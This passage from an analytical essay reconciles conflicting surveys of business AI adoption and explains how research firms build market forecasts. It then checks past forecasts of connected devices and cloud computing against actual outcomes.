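The US projection may be too high because the production rate it starts from may count firms that the European rate leaves out. The examples in the European question on production include predictive maintenance, drones and assembly robots, while the old BTOS examples included virtual agents and natural language processing. A consultancy that wrote its reports with a chatbot could easily have said yes to the US question and no to the European one.

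The projection is also sensitive to its starting point. The St. Louis Fed notes that the 10% production rate of October 2025 would predict that 45% of firms use AI for any purpose. No European country had a production rate as high as 10%, so that figure extrapolates beyond the data. The BTOS's own supplement is better evidence that the new question undercounts AI use, and it suggests a smaller error.

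### How much does weighting explain?

Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they differ in what they count and whom they sample. His figures for the size of US firms make it possible to calculate how much difference the weighting makes.

The U.S. Census Bureau reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, as did 32% of firms with 100 to 249. The example below uses assumed rates of 27% and 17% for the two smaller groups, which is consistent with an overall rate between 17% and 20%.

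| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Rate of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

Multiplying each rate by the group's share and adding up the results gives:

- firm-weighted rate = 0.950 × 17 + 0.026 × 27 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 ≈ 18%
- employment-weighted rate = 0.266 × 17 + 0.076 × 27 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 ≈ 30%

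The Census Bureau calculated 18% and 32% from individual responses. The example gives slightly lower figures because it treats all firms with at least 250 employees alike, although the very largest use AI the most. Repeating the example with the October 2026 rates in Willison's chart gives about 23% and 34%.

Weighting therefore raises the BTOS rate by about 14 points, which is less than a quarter of the original 60-point gap with the executives' 78%.

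The calculation can also start from the executive survey. If every respondent counts once, that survey gives 69.4%. This is not an estimate for all US firms, because 27% of the respondents worked at firms with 250 or more employees, and fewer than 1% of US firms are that large. Suppose, though, that *x* is the adoption rate at all firms with fewer than 250 employees and *y* the rate at larger ones. If the survey's weights match the employment shares in the table, then:

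- 0.726*x* + 0.274*y* = 69.4 (each respondent counted once)
- 0.438*x* + 0.562*y* = 78 (respondents weighted by employment)

The solution is roughly *x* = 61% and *y* = 91%, and counting every US firm once would give about 61%. If AI use also rises with size among smaller firms, the answer is lower. Rates of 49%, 64%, 79% and 93% for the four size groups fit both results almost as well and imply that about 50% of US firms use AI. For the overall rate to be as low as 27%, adoption would have to jump from 24% at firms with fewer than 50 employees to 98% at all larger firms. Allen reports that the two smallest size groups in this survey had fairly similar rates, which rules out such a jump.

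So even after correcting for firm size, the executive survey implies a rate of AI use about three times the BTOS's. Weighting and sampling may be the largest single cause of the gap, as Allen argues, but most of it must come from other causes.

The old question's wording also reduced the effect of weighting by employment. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* gave an employment-weighted rate of 11% on the old question, compared with a firm-weighted 10%. Only answers to the broader question showed how much more large firms were using AI.

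The worker survey is a further reason to think that the BTOS estimate is too low. If 41% of workers use AI at work, then the firms where someone uses it must employ at least 41% of workers, and probably many more, since few firms have every employee using it. The BTOS rate was only 32% when weighted by employment. The supplement's broader measure, which counts firms where workers use AI in their tasks, came to 41% with the same weighting, but that would fit the worker survey only if nearly every employee at those firms used AI. Either the worker survey's estimate is too high or the BTOS estimate is too low. The surveys also cover slightly different populations, since the BTOS leaves out government offices and self-employed people, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

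### Wording, respondents and appearances

When both surveys are weighted by employment, the gap between the BTOS and the executive survey is 46 points. The executive survey's list of technologies could explain much of it. In that survey, firms that used language models employed 54% of the labour force, and firms whose executives ticked only other technologies employed another 24%. A warehouse company might tick "robotics" on that list and still answer no to the BTOS, whose examples did not include robots.

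Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may also have come to think the survey asks about substantial uses of AI, because the same firms had seen the older, narrower question. The Census Bureau draws a new sample every year, and collection from the previous one ended on 26 July 2026. If memories of the old wording had been holding down the reported rate of AI use, the rate should have jumped when new firms replaced the old ones. It rose from 21.5% to 21.8%, a typical increase for two weeks.

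Yotzov and colleagues instead favour the explanation that senior executives know more about their firms' use of AI than the people who answer the BTOS. Some BTOS respondents clearly don't know whether their firms use AI, but most of them say so. About 11% chose "do not know" in late 2025, and counting all their firms as AI users would have put the rate at 29%.

Germany provides a better test, because Eurostat's survey there also goes to well-informed people and lists technologies. It found that 26% of German firms used AI, while Yotzov and colleagues' executive survey found 65%. For text generation, the figures were 9% and 46% respectively.

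Several things other than knowledge could produce a gap like this. The executive survey took place about a year later, when AI use was growing quickly, and its German figures are weighted by employment. Bick and colleagues also note that large firms seem to be overrepresented, at least in the US sample, and that executives report how often they personally use AI before they answer for the firm. Recalling their own use of ChatGPT may make them more likely to tick "text generation" for the firm. Nobody has yet tested this by running the survey without the personal question.

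Low response is a possible problem for the BTOS. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a response rate of around 10% for the second supplement, or about 117,000 businesses. Firms can't volunteer for the survey, because the Census Bureau chooses its sample from a list of all employers, but those uninterested in AI may still ignore the questionnaire. If firms that use AI are more likely to respond, the BTOS estimate of AI use is too high. But the questionnaire is mostly about revenue, staffing and demand, so interest in AI probably has less effect on who responds than it would in a survey about AI.

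Executives may also exaggerate because they want their firms to look modern. Allen suggests that this bias may have changed direction, though he calls for more research. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security, so employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. More recently, investors and boards have wanted to hear that firms are using AI to become more efficient, which puts pressure on senior leaders in particular. However, about nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had not improved their firm's productivity, and people trying to impress would probably have claimed some benefit.

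McKinsey's 88% makes the executives' 78% look more credible, but the two figures don't independently confirm each other, because both come largely from managers and large firms make up a far larger share of both samples than of the economy.

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of people who use it, and the executive survey as an upper limit on how many workers have access to it. This advice is sensible if readers treat the BTOS figure as a low estimate. For late 2025, the supplement implies that more than 23% of US firms used AI in some way, and the European projection of 34% is probably too high.

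### Two years of low official figures

Between September 2023 and November 2025, the official figure was the misleading one. It reasonably answered the Census Bureau's question, but most people who cited it wanted to know whether firms used AI at all. A forecaster in early 2025 who distrusted industry surveys and relied on the official 7% would have underestimated the share of firms using AI by a factor of at least 1.7, judging by the later change of wording, and possibly by a factor of nearly five, judging by the European pattern.

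Researchers made this mistake too. The St. Louis Fed notes that in several early papers, researchers took the low BTOS rate as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. They then had to explain why 35% to 40% of workers used AI but only 5% to 7% of firms did, and what this gap meant for productivity. One popular explanation was that employees were using AI secretly. Some do, but much of the apparent gap comes from the narrow BTOS question.

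The Economist reported that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a point to 11% and concluded that demand for AI was "surprisingly flimsy". The 11% was the share of Americans who worked at firms using AI in production, but The Economist described it as the share using AI at work. In the same month, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI in their jobs, and the Census Bureau's new question soon gave an employment-weighted rate of 32%.

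A narrow question can still track a trend correctly, so the fall may have been real, though it did not last.

The idea that AI was spreading slowly was also partly right. On the corrected question, more than four in five US firms at the end of 2025 had not used AI in the previous two weeks, and about three in four had not by November 2026. The mistake was to treat a figure for one kind of use as a figure for all kinds.

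## How does a research firm produce a market forecast?

Unlike a survey, which describes something that has already happened, a market forecast extends an uncertain estimate of current sales several years into the future. Research firms follow broadly the same steps. Futurum, for example, defines a market, adds up the revenue of named suppliers, and projects the total forward.

### Defining the market and estimating current sales

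The forecaster first decides which products belong to the market. Research firms also sell these definitions separately. IDC (2024) charges $7,500 for a 14-page document that defines types of server. When Forrester forecast the cloud computing market in 2011, it found that technology no longer clearly separated a cloud from an ordinary data centre, so it defined the cloud by how customers paid for it and divided the market into 12 segments.

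A definition can affect the market as well as the forecast. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) describes an English council that was buying customer-management software, which one of the researchers observed for almost a year. The council asked Gartner about the supplier it preferred, but none of the Gartner analysts it reached had heard of the company, and one advised against the purchase. The supplier replied that its product didn't fit Gartner's categories. Another analyst then met the supplier, was impressed and told the council not to give its obscurity too much weight, but the council dropped the company anyway. Sales of a product that fits no category are also likely to be missing from the forecaster's total.

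The firm next estimates actual sales. The latest year this estimate covers is called the base year. Gartner estimates the revenue of 900 suppliers from surveys, company briefings, financial filings, trade associations and government statistics. It then divides each supplier's revenue among the markets where the supplier sells. This division requires a lot of judgement for AI, because few companies report AI sales separately. If a software company adds an AI assistant to an existing subscription and raises the price, an analyst could count the price rise, the whole subscription or something in between.

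Even figures for a year that has ended can change considerably. In September 2025, Gartner put 2025 spending on AI services at $283 billion, in a table reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. By May 2026, its figure for the same category and year was $436 billion, 54% more (Gartner, 2026). Better data, a wider definition or both could explain the increase.

### Counting devices in use

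Forecasts for physical devices usually give the installed base, which is the number in use at a given time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) describes how research firms calculate it for internet-connected devices. They collect annual sales from manufacturers and distributors, subtract the devices that people replace or throw away, and add what remains from earlier years. Some also adjust for devices that buyers never connect:

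- devices in use this year = last year's devices × (1 − share retired) + this year's sales × share connected

Manufacturers know how many devices they sold, but the shares that are switched on and connected to the internet are mostly guesses. An analyst at the research firm IHS Markit estimated that 90% of communications devices, including phones, were switched on, but that perhaps only 50% of internet-capable gadgets for cars were ever connected.

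Guesses about how many devices owners retire and connect can matter more than the sales data. Suppose a billion devices are in use and manufacturers sell 400 million a year. If owners retire 10% a year and connect 90% of new devices, about 2.1 billion will be in use after five years. If they retire 20% and connect 50%, the number stays at one billion. A forecaster with perfect sales data could therefore be wrong by about a factor of two.

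### Projecting growth

Gartner builds a model of each market, identifies the main influences on spending and makes assumptions about them. Its standard forecasts cover two past years and five future ones. Forrester's cloud forecast included assumptions about when each segment would run out of new customers and how quickly competition would push prices down. Forrester predicted that the market for basic computing rented from public clouds would shrink as prices fell, even though adoption would remain high, but that market grew enormously.

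Firms also differ over whether to start from the whole market or from individual uses. Most early forecasts for connected devices were top-down. Gartner, for instance, combined an analysis of product categories, an estimate of devices per person and a limit on what the economy could afford. Cisco, a network equipment supplier, worked from the bottom up. According to IoT Analytics' *IoT Market* (2014), Cisco examined 50 uses, calculated the value of each and estimated what they would be worth if the whole world adopted them. Because this method assumes worldwide adoption, it tends to measure potential rather than likely sales.

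The amount of checking varies. A senior Gartner analyst told Pollock and Williams that publishing a piece of research took 42 days and that as many as 17 people might review a controversial one. A Forrester analyst told Tech Monitor that analysts are "pretty much left alone" when making predictions, although the firm reviews the accuracy of its security predictions every year.

Most published forecasts express the result as a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly growth that would turn the starting value into the final one. Over *n* years:

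- growth rate = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1/n) − 1
- final value = starting value × (1 + growth rate)^n

Small differences in the growth rate become large over a decade. A $10 billion market reaches $138 billion after ten years of 30% annual growth, but $289 billion at 40%. Overestimating the market's size in the base year by 20% makes the final figure only 20% too high.

This makes it risky to extend a growth rate beyond the years it was meant for. Gartner's May 2026 figures imply that AI spending will grow by about 41% a year between 2025 and 2027. Continuing that rate to 2035 would give annual spending of about $54 trillion, well above the current annual output of the United States. Gartner made no such projection, and in its figures growth slows from 47% in 2026 to 35% in 2027.

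Six months later, in November, Gartner revised its forecast of a slowdown. It predicted growth of 47.5% for 2027 and raised its total for that year from $3.5 trillion to $4 trillion. Nearly all the increase came from infrastructure, such as servers and chips. Revisions like this are routine. EMARKETER, another forecasting firm, updates most of its forecasts at least twice a year.

### S-shaped adoption curves

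Adoption of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, in which growth is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again as the number of users approaches a ceiling. No technology can keep gaining users at a constant percentage rate, because it eventually runs out of potential new users.

Forecasters often use a version that Frank Bass introduced in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested on sales of 11 consumer products. Bass assumed that the more people have already bought a product, the more likely the rest are to buy it. In each period:

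- new adopters = (*p* + *q* × *A* ÷ *M*) × (*M* − *A*)

Here *M* is the number of people who will ever adopt the product and *A* is the number who already have, so the second bracket is the number who have yet to adopt it. The first bracket is the chance that each of them adopts in this period. It has a constant part, *p*, for people who would buy the product whether or not others had, and a part that grows with the number of existing users, at a rate set by *q*.

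*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature controller with *M* = 16 million, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.41. Nobody owns a controller at the start, so 0.1 × 16 million = 1.6 million people buy one in the first year. In the second year, the chance of buying rises to 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 14.1%, and 14.4 million people remain, so about 2.0 million buy. Sales reach about 2.5 million in the fourth year and then fall because fewer people are left to buy.

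The basic model covers only first purchases. It forecasts the number of companies using AI better than it forecasts AI revenue, because a company can renew its subscription and spend more each year.

The difficulty is that early data contain very little information about the ceiling. If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve:

- growth = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y* ÷ *L*)

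where *y* is current adoption, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. While *y* is small, the bracket is close to one, so the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. The table compares two curves that both start at 1% adoption with *k* = 0.4.

| Years since the start | Adoption if the ceiling is 30% | Adoption if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 6.9% |
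| 10 | 20% | 34% |
| 15 | 28% | 74% |

After three years, the difference between these two curves is too small for an ordinary survey to detect, but one technology eventually has three times as many users as the other.

Forecasting from real data is even harder, because adoption need not follow a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that early data come entirely from enthusiasts. If more cautious people behave differently, the early data may be no guide to where adoption will stop. The paper also gives examples of curves that match exactly until halfway to the ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect early data couldn't distinguish them.

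Studies of solar panels illustrate the problem. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) compared many countries and found that for most of them, including China and the United States, the data could not directly show how large the market would become. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) produced a good estimate for home solar installations, but only because growth had already peaked. Its estimated ceiling was just 6% above the number already installed.

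When forecasters fit an S-curve too early, they usually put the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that the fitting procedure flattens the curve as soon as the data allow. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, and they suggest treating such an estimate as a minimum in most cases. By that rule of thumb, someone who fitted a curve to the BTOS rate of about 25% in November 2026 might predict that AI use would level off near 50% of US firms, even if it would eventually reach 90%. Forecasts that assume a constant growth rate tend to err in the opposite direction, by being too high.

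Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from something other than sales data, such as a survey of people's intentions to buy. Another option is to copy the curve of a similar product. But most well-documented products succeeded, so a forecast that relies on them assumes the new product will succeed too.

### Why published totals differ

A forecaster can choose among very different figures for the size of the AI market in any one year. The table gives Gartner's figures for 2026. All come from its May forecast except the last, which comes from a July release by Gartner (2026).

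| Category | Forecast spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models | $33 billion |
| AI software | $453 billion |
| AI services | $586 billion |
| AI infrastructure | $1,432 billion |
| All AI, including smaller categories | $2,596 billion |
| All information technology | $6,370 billion |

The total for all AI is 80 times the figure for models, so two firms could publish very different estimates of "the AI market" even if they agreed on every sale. Estimates also vary with the date of the forecast, though by less. In September 2025 Gartner expected total AI spending in 2026 to be just over $2 trillion, and its November 2026 announcement implies about $2.7 trillion.

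Much of the range comes from what the forecaster counts as part of the market. CRN Asia's *Top 6 AI markets in US$1.5 trillion industry* lists smartphones with generative AI among the largest categories in the September forecast, so a person who replaced a broken phone could have added several hundred dollars to AI spending without ever using the new phone's AI features. The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* notes that existing software also moves into the AI category when its makers add AI functions, however minor. The market can then grow even if customers buy the same products as before, as happened with cloud computing.

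The way a firm defines a market can also make its figure surprisingly small. Gartner's forecast of $33 billion for AI models in 2026 is less than the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic early that year, which was about $44 billion by the AI Index's figures. Gartner may count chatbot subscriptions as software rather than AI models, or it may have underestimated sales.

Research firms disagreed even more widely about connected devices, in estimates for a year that was already under way. MarketsandMarkets put the industry's 2014 revenue at $129 billion, and IDC put it at $2.3 trillion, about 18 times as much.

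Totals also grow when a forecaster counts the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI assistant. The software company pays $40 of this to the developer of the underlying model, the developer spends $30 of that on rented computing, and the cloud company spends $20 of that on chips. Adding up every supplier's sales gives an AI market of $190, although the only customer outside the industry paid $100.

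Gartner's infrastructure category includes chips, servers and rented computing, and its total adds software and services. Gartner may remove some of the overlap between these items, but its May press release doesn't mention doing so. Such a total can be useful to a chip maker, which earns money from every sale, but it is a poor measure of deployment because cloud companies buy servers before anyone uses them. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said that technology companies had driven most AI spending so far and that other businesses had "yet to really flex their spending potential".

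The largest figures are often estimates of business value, not sales. IoT Analytics compared four forecasts of what connected devices would be worth to the economy, and each used a different concept. Cisco's $19 trillion was "value at stake" over ten years, an average of $1.9 trillion a year, while McKinsey estimated "potential economic value" in a single year, 2025. General Electric forecast a contribution to world output, and Gartner forecast "economic value-add".

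### Inexpensive reports

Large research firms track their markets continuously. IDC, for example, covers more than 3,000 suppliers and updates its data monthly, quarterly or twice a year. Many of the growth rates in news stories and company presentations come instead from publishers that sell reports, at a few thousand dollars each, on thousands of unrelated markets.

These publishers advertise through press releases. *Industry To Witness Amazing Growth, But Then, So Is Every Industry* (invidis, 2024), an article in the digital signage trade press, describes one company that announced "amazing growth" by 2032 for digital signage, dune buggy tours and road milling machine rental in the same week. The writer counted 40 such markets before stopping. The company's reports cost $2,750.

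The figures can look very precise. In October 2025, Spherical Insights (2025) forecast that the world market for smart pacifiers would grow from $431.61 million in 2024 to $762.74 million in 2035, at 5.31% a year. Nobody can predict 2035 sales to the nearest $10,000. For some markets, even the base-year figure is doubtful. In FreshPlaza's *Lucrative business*, a compiler of produce statistics said that a global analysis of organic vegetables would be impossible because most countries publish no data.

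A former employee of one of these publishers explained the method to IPVM, a security industry publication, for its *Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* (2019). An analyst finds an older figure from a firm such as Gartner, say $100 million for 2015, and extends it at a convenient growth rate to about $125 million in 2019 and $180 million in 2024. The analyst then splits the total among products and services in arbitrary proportions, such as 60:25:15. A few interviewees approve the numbers in return for free summaries and discounts. The source was anonymous and described one employer's practices. The same source said that 1% or 2% of the studies were sound because an analyst had done the work properly.

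By this account, most buyers are middle managers who need an outside figure for a presentation, care little whether it is right, and can't afford a large firm's report, which costs five to ten times as much. Parmenter (2026), in a commentary for an electronics newsletter, likewise argues that such publishers survive because companies keep buying from them, and that publishers in trouble reopen under new names.

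Some errors in these reports are easy to spot. Streaming Media Blog's *Recent CDN Market Sizing Reports Are Flat Out Wrong* examined reports on content delivery networks, which speed up websites and video by storing copies close to users. One report included revenue from data security and cloud storage, and another named leading suppliers that didn't sell the service.

Several publishers may agree on a market's size because they all started from the same Gartner estimate. Respectable firms also draw on each other's work, as EMARKETER openly does. A forecaster who averages five published growth rates may therefore have far fewer than five independent estimates.

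### Estimates as signals

Analysts can reasonably defend early forecasts that disagree. Vernon Turner of IDC told IEEE Spectrum that in a new market it was more practical to treat the estimates as a signal than to focus on specific numbers. Bob Heile, who led work on wireless standards, similarly said that more and more things were gaining the ability to connect, as analysts had predicted.

Pollock and Williams found that audiences could be equally relaxed. At a conference for university IT staff, a Gartner analyst showed more than 200 people his old predictions, including one from 1996 that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few thought it had come true even by the time of the talk, and people laughed during the session. Pollock and Williams say that analysts hardly defend such loose predictions but carefully defend their market definitions and supplier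 rankings. They didn't study forecasts of market size, which have features of both because analysts build them from detailed sales data but few customers check the results five years later.

The signal defence works for a company that only wants to know whether to pay attention to a technology, but it doesn't fit the other purposes for which firms sell forecasts. Peter Middleton of Gartner told IEEE Spectrum that forecasts help companies decide whether to enter a market and investors decide where to put their money. Those decisions depend on how big the market will be as well as whether it will grow. In 2014 every major forecast for connected devices predicted growth, but the estimates for 2020 ranged from 18 billion to 50 billion. A chip maker planning for the highest estimate would have needed almost three times as much factory capacity as one planning for the lowest.

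## How accurate were forecasts for connected devices and cloud computing?

The best-known forecasts for both technologies were for 2020, so it is now possible to check them. Ericsson and Cisco predicted more than twice as many connected devices as there turned out to be. Forrester made the opposite mistake about cloud computing, and its first detailed forecast came to only about 60% of eventual sales. A simple measure of such errors is:

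- ratio = forecast ÷ outcome

A ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. The ratio is only useful if the forecast and the outcome measure the same thing, which they often don't in published comparisons.

### Fifty billion devices

In February 2010 Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the mobile network equipment supplier Ericsson, cited the prospect of 50 billion connected devices when he urged the telecoms industry to pursue new business (Ericsson, *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband*, 2010). Two months later he gave shareholders a date of 2020 for that figure. Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010) calls the figure a "vision" and gives no method. Vestberg's examples of already connected devices were laptops and advanced handsets, so the 50 billion included phones and computers.

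Cisco published the same number a year later. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, predicted 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020, again including phones. He described his method, but it doesn't produce his figures. He started from an estimate of 500 million devices in 2003 and a study of routing data which found that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years:

- devices in year *t* = 500 million × 2^((*t* − 2003) ÷ 5.32)

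This gives about 1.2 billion devices in 2010 and 4.6 billion in 2020. Evans's figures for those years were 12.5 billion and 50 billion, more than ten times as many. The 12.5 billion was Cisco's estimate, which he attributed to the rapid spread of smartphones and tablets. Doubling that estimate every five years gives the 2020 forecast.

Cisco's starting figure was probably too high. Cisco (2013) later estimated that about 10 billion things were connected, fewer than its figure for 2010, though it may have changed what it counted. According to Constellation Research's *The Internet of Things and Change*, Machina Research put the total for 2011 at 9 billion and forecast 24 billion for 2020. At Evans's growth rate of about 15% a year, Machina's 9 billion would have grown to 31 billion by 2020.

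The actual number of connected devices was about 22 billion. By Machina's figures, Cisco's forecast was 1.6 times too high because of its starting figure and a further 1.4 times too high because of its growth rate. This split is rough, because nobody had a reliable count even for past years. Brookings (2015) charted connected devices since 1995 and warned that many of the points were best guesses.

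IBM went much further and predicted a trillion connected devices by 2015. Network Computing's *IBM's Smarter Planet Evolves From Vendor-Push To Market-Pull* lists this forecast among the reasons IBM gave for growing demand for its Smarter Planet products. A conference chapter, *Internet of Things*, repeats the forecast and counts smartphones and tablets among the devices. The highest estimate IEEE Spectrum found for 2016, which also included phones and computers, was 17.6 billion, so IBM's forecast was more than 50 times too high.

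The usual source for the number of connected devices in 2020 is IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020), which counted 21.7 billion. Of these, 11.7 billion were "internet of things" (IoT) devices, meaning connected objects other than phones and computers. IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2021* (2021) corrected the IoT figure to 11.3 billion. Ericsson (2020) separately estimated 12.6 billion IoT connections, roughly in line with IoT Analytics' count.

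The 50 billion forecast was 2.3 times the full 21.7 billion. Some critics have overstated the error. Security Buyer's *41 billion missing IoT devices* reports a claim by Eseye, which sells IoT connections, that 41 billion devices were missing. Eseye subtracted an estimate of 9 billion from the 50 billion, but 9 billion is too low even for a count without phones. The shortfall was about 28 billion on IoT Analytics' figures.

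### Lower forecasts with narrower definitions

In June 2015, Ericsson cut its forecast for 2020 from 50 billion connected devices to 26 billion. Total Telecom's *Ericsson in U-turn over 50bn connected devices prediction* quotes the company as saying that the new forecast confirmed it was "well on the way" to 50 billion. Four months later, Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, was still predicting 50 billion by 2020 (Fortune, 2015). Evans, who had left Cisco, lowered his forecast to 30 billion.

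By 2016 research firms had also published forecasts for 2020 that were well below 50 billion devices. IHS Markit expected 30.7 billion and IDC expected 28.1 billion. Gartner (2014) forecast 25 billion, Gartner (2015) cut that to 20.8 billion, and the firm later cut it to 20.4 billion.

Gartner and IDC left out phones, tablets and computers, so their forecasts should be compared with the 11.7 billion other connected devices, not the total of 21.7 billion. Gartner's forecast of 20.8 billion was therefore 1.8 times too high, although it was close to the total. IDC's was 2.4 times too high, slightly worse than Cisco's, even though IDC still stood by it four years before the target date. IHS Markit counted phones and computers, so its forecast was only 1.4 times too high, despite being 10 billion higher than Gartner's.

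Part of this error may come from differences in what the firms counted as a device. IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) gives estimates for 2016 of 6.4 billion from Gartner and 9 billion from IDC, both excluding phones and computers. Both firms expected the number to grow by about a third a year. It actually grew by about 16% a year if Gartner's 2016 estimate was right, or 7% if IDC's was, so both firms expected far too much growth either way.

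Gartner's forecast for cars was among its worst. In 2014 it forecast 3.5 billion connected automotive devices for 2020. Gartner's *5.8 Billion Enterprise and Automotive IoT Endpoints Will Be in Use* (2019) lowered the 2020 forecast to 0.47 billion. By then Gartner was using a new method that started from the projects organisations were carrying out. Its new total for business and automotive devices was 5.8 billion, about half the 11.8 billion it had forecast for similar categories in 2014. The new total left out consumer devices, so comparing it directly with the old forecast of 25 billion would exaggerate the fall.

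### One firm's forecasts for 2025

IoT Analytics' forecasts for connected devices in 2025 became less accurate before they improved. All of them exclude phones and computers.

In mid-2018 the firm forecast 21.5 billion devices for 2025. It raised the forecast to 30.9 billion in late 2020 and cut it to 27.1 billion in 2021. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that the firm expected 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, based on data for the first half of the year. Compared with that figure, the 2018 forecast was 2% too high, the 2020 forecast 46% too high and the 2021 forecast 28% too high.

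IoT Analytics gave three main reasons for raising its forecast in 2020. The number of devices in China had grown enormously, people were buying more fitness wearables and smart speakers, and low-power networks had made it practical to connect things like water meters and fire hydrants. These developments were real but too small to justify the new forecast. For example, the firm expected low-power networks to connect 2.5 billion devices by 2025. Even if the 2018 forecast had left out all of these, they would account for only about a quarter of the 9.4 billion devices the firm added.

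The revised forecast required growth of 21% a year from 2020, but actual growth was about 13%. Other organisations were more cautious at the time. GSMA's *IoT Connections Forecast* (2020), from the trade body for mobile operators, predicted 24 billion for 2025, and Ericsson's figures from November 2020 also imply about 24 billion.

A likely explanation is that the analysts projected two strong years forward. The firm blamed its later cut on the pandemic and a shortage of chips. The chip shortage was hard to foresee, but the pandemic was well under way when the firm published its highest forecast. The 2018 forecast may also have looked accurate partly by luck, since the outcome would probably have been higher without those two shocks. A newer forecast can therefore be worse than an older one, though we can't tell from a single firm's record how often this happens.

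The same firm also supplies both the forecasts and the counts used to check them. It could make an old forecast look accurate by changing what it counts, and it sells research to some of the companies it writes about. Still, it corrected its 2020 count downwards and published shortfalls against its own forecasts, which a firm protecting its reputation might have avoided. Ericsson's 2020 count provides some outside support, but it can't confirm the 2025 figure.

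IoT Analytics now expects 39 billion IoT devices in 2030. With about 10 billion phones and computers, the total would be close to 50 billion, ten years later than Ericsson and Cisco predicted.

### Three forecasts of the cloud market

Public cloud services are computing services that customers rent over the internet from a shared supplier. The main layers are applications, such as online payroll software; platforms for building software; and infrastructure, such as basic processing and storage. Forrester also included business-process services. Rigsby's example, in *Forrester Predicts SaaS Will Own All Other Cloud Segments*, is a company that hands over its whole payroll department and not only the software.

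In April 2011 Forrester forecast that the public cloud market would reach $159 billion in 2020. It raised the forecast to $191 billion in 2014. Forrester analyst Andrew Bartels told Computerworld that "you need to update your forecast to keep up with reality". In 2016 Forrester raised the forecast again, to $236 billion, in *Public Cloud Market Will Grow To $236 Billion In 2020*.

Gartner (2021) put actual spending in 2020 at $314 billion, and IDC put it at $312 billion. But neither total matches Forrester's definition, because Gartner's includes $23 billion for managing and securing cloud services and IDC's includes $49 billion for a separate category of system software.

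Business-process services are a bigger problem for the comparison. In 2011 Forrester expected them to bring in only about $10 billion by 2020, whereas Gartner's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market Is Forecast to Reach $204 Billion* (2016) already put them at $39 billion for 2015. The two firms must have been counting different things, so the best comparison uses only applications, platforms and infrastructure.

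| Layer, 2020 | Forrester's 2011 forecast | Outcome (Gartner) | Outcome (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | $132.5 billion | $120.7 billion | $148.4 billion |
| Platforms | $11.9 billion | $58.9 billion | $47.6 billion |
| Infrastructure | $4.8 billion | $64.3 billion | $67.2 billion |
| Total | $149.2 billion | $243.9 billion | $263.2 billion |

Forrester's 2011 forecast was 61% of the outcome Gartner reported and 57% of the outcome IDC reported. Its later forecasts for the same three layers were closer, at 73% and 90% of Gartner's figure. The forecast figures for applications and platforms come from Trend Micro's *Forrester cloud market to hit $240 billion by 2020* (2011), and IDC's outcomes come from IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Microsoft Azure now tied with AWS as top global cloud services provider* (2021).

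These outcomes are uncertain because Gartner and IDC revised their spending estimates. In April 2021 Gartner (2021) put total spending in 2020 at $270 billion, then raised this by 16% within four months. Forrester's 2016 forecast was 5% too high, rather than 10% too low, by the April figures for the three layers, which Datamation's *End-user spending on the public cloud* reprints. IDC raised its total for 2019 from $233 billion to $252 billion. The 2011 forecast was clearly too low by any of these counts, but whether the 2016 forecast was too high or too low depends on the count used.

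### Gartner's $411 billion

In October 2017, Gartner (2017) forecast that the public cloud market would reach $411 billion in 2020, including $151 billion of "cloud advertising". The total was about 30% more than the $314 billion Gartner later reported, but because it included so much advertising, Gartner may not have made the opposite mistake to Forrester. Advertising had made up nearly half of the cloud market as Gartner defined it since at least 2011, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Cloud Services Market to Surpass $109 Billion in 2012*.

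Gartner then dropped advertising from the definition. In April 2018, Gartner (2018) forecast $260.2 billion for 2020, almost the same as its October 2017 forecast without advertising, which was $260.3 billion. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that Gartner had cut its forecast by more than a third. On the matching definition, the 2017 forecast was too low, at 0.83 times the outcome.

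The change of definition has misled people who looked back at old forecasts. Datamation's *Has Cloud Computing Lived Up to the Hype?* concluded in 2017 that Forrester's $159 billion forecast was far too low, partly because Gartner had valued the 2016 market at $220 billion. The conclusion was right, but Gartner's figure included $90 billion of advertising and only $129 billion for the rest of the market.

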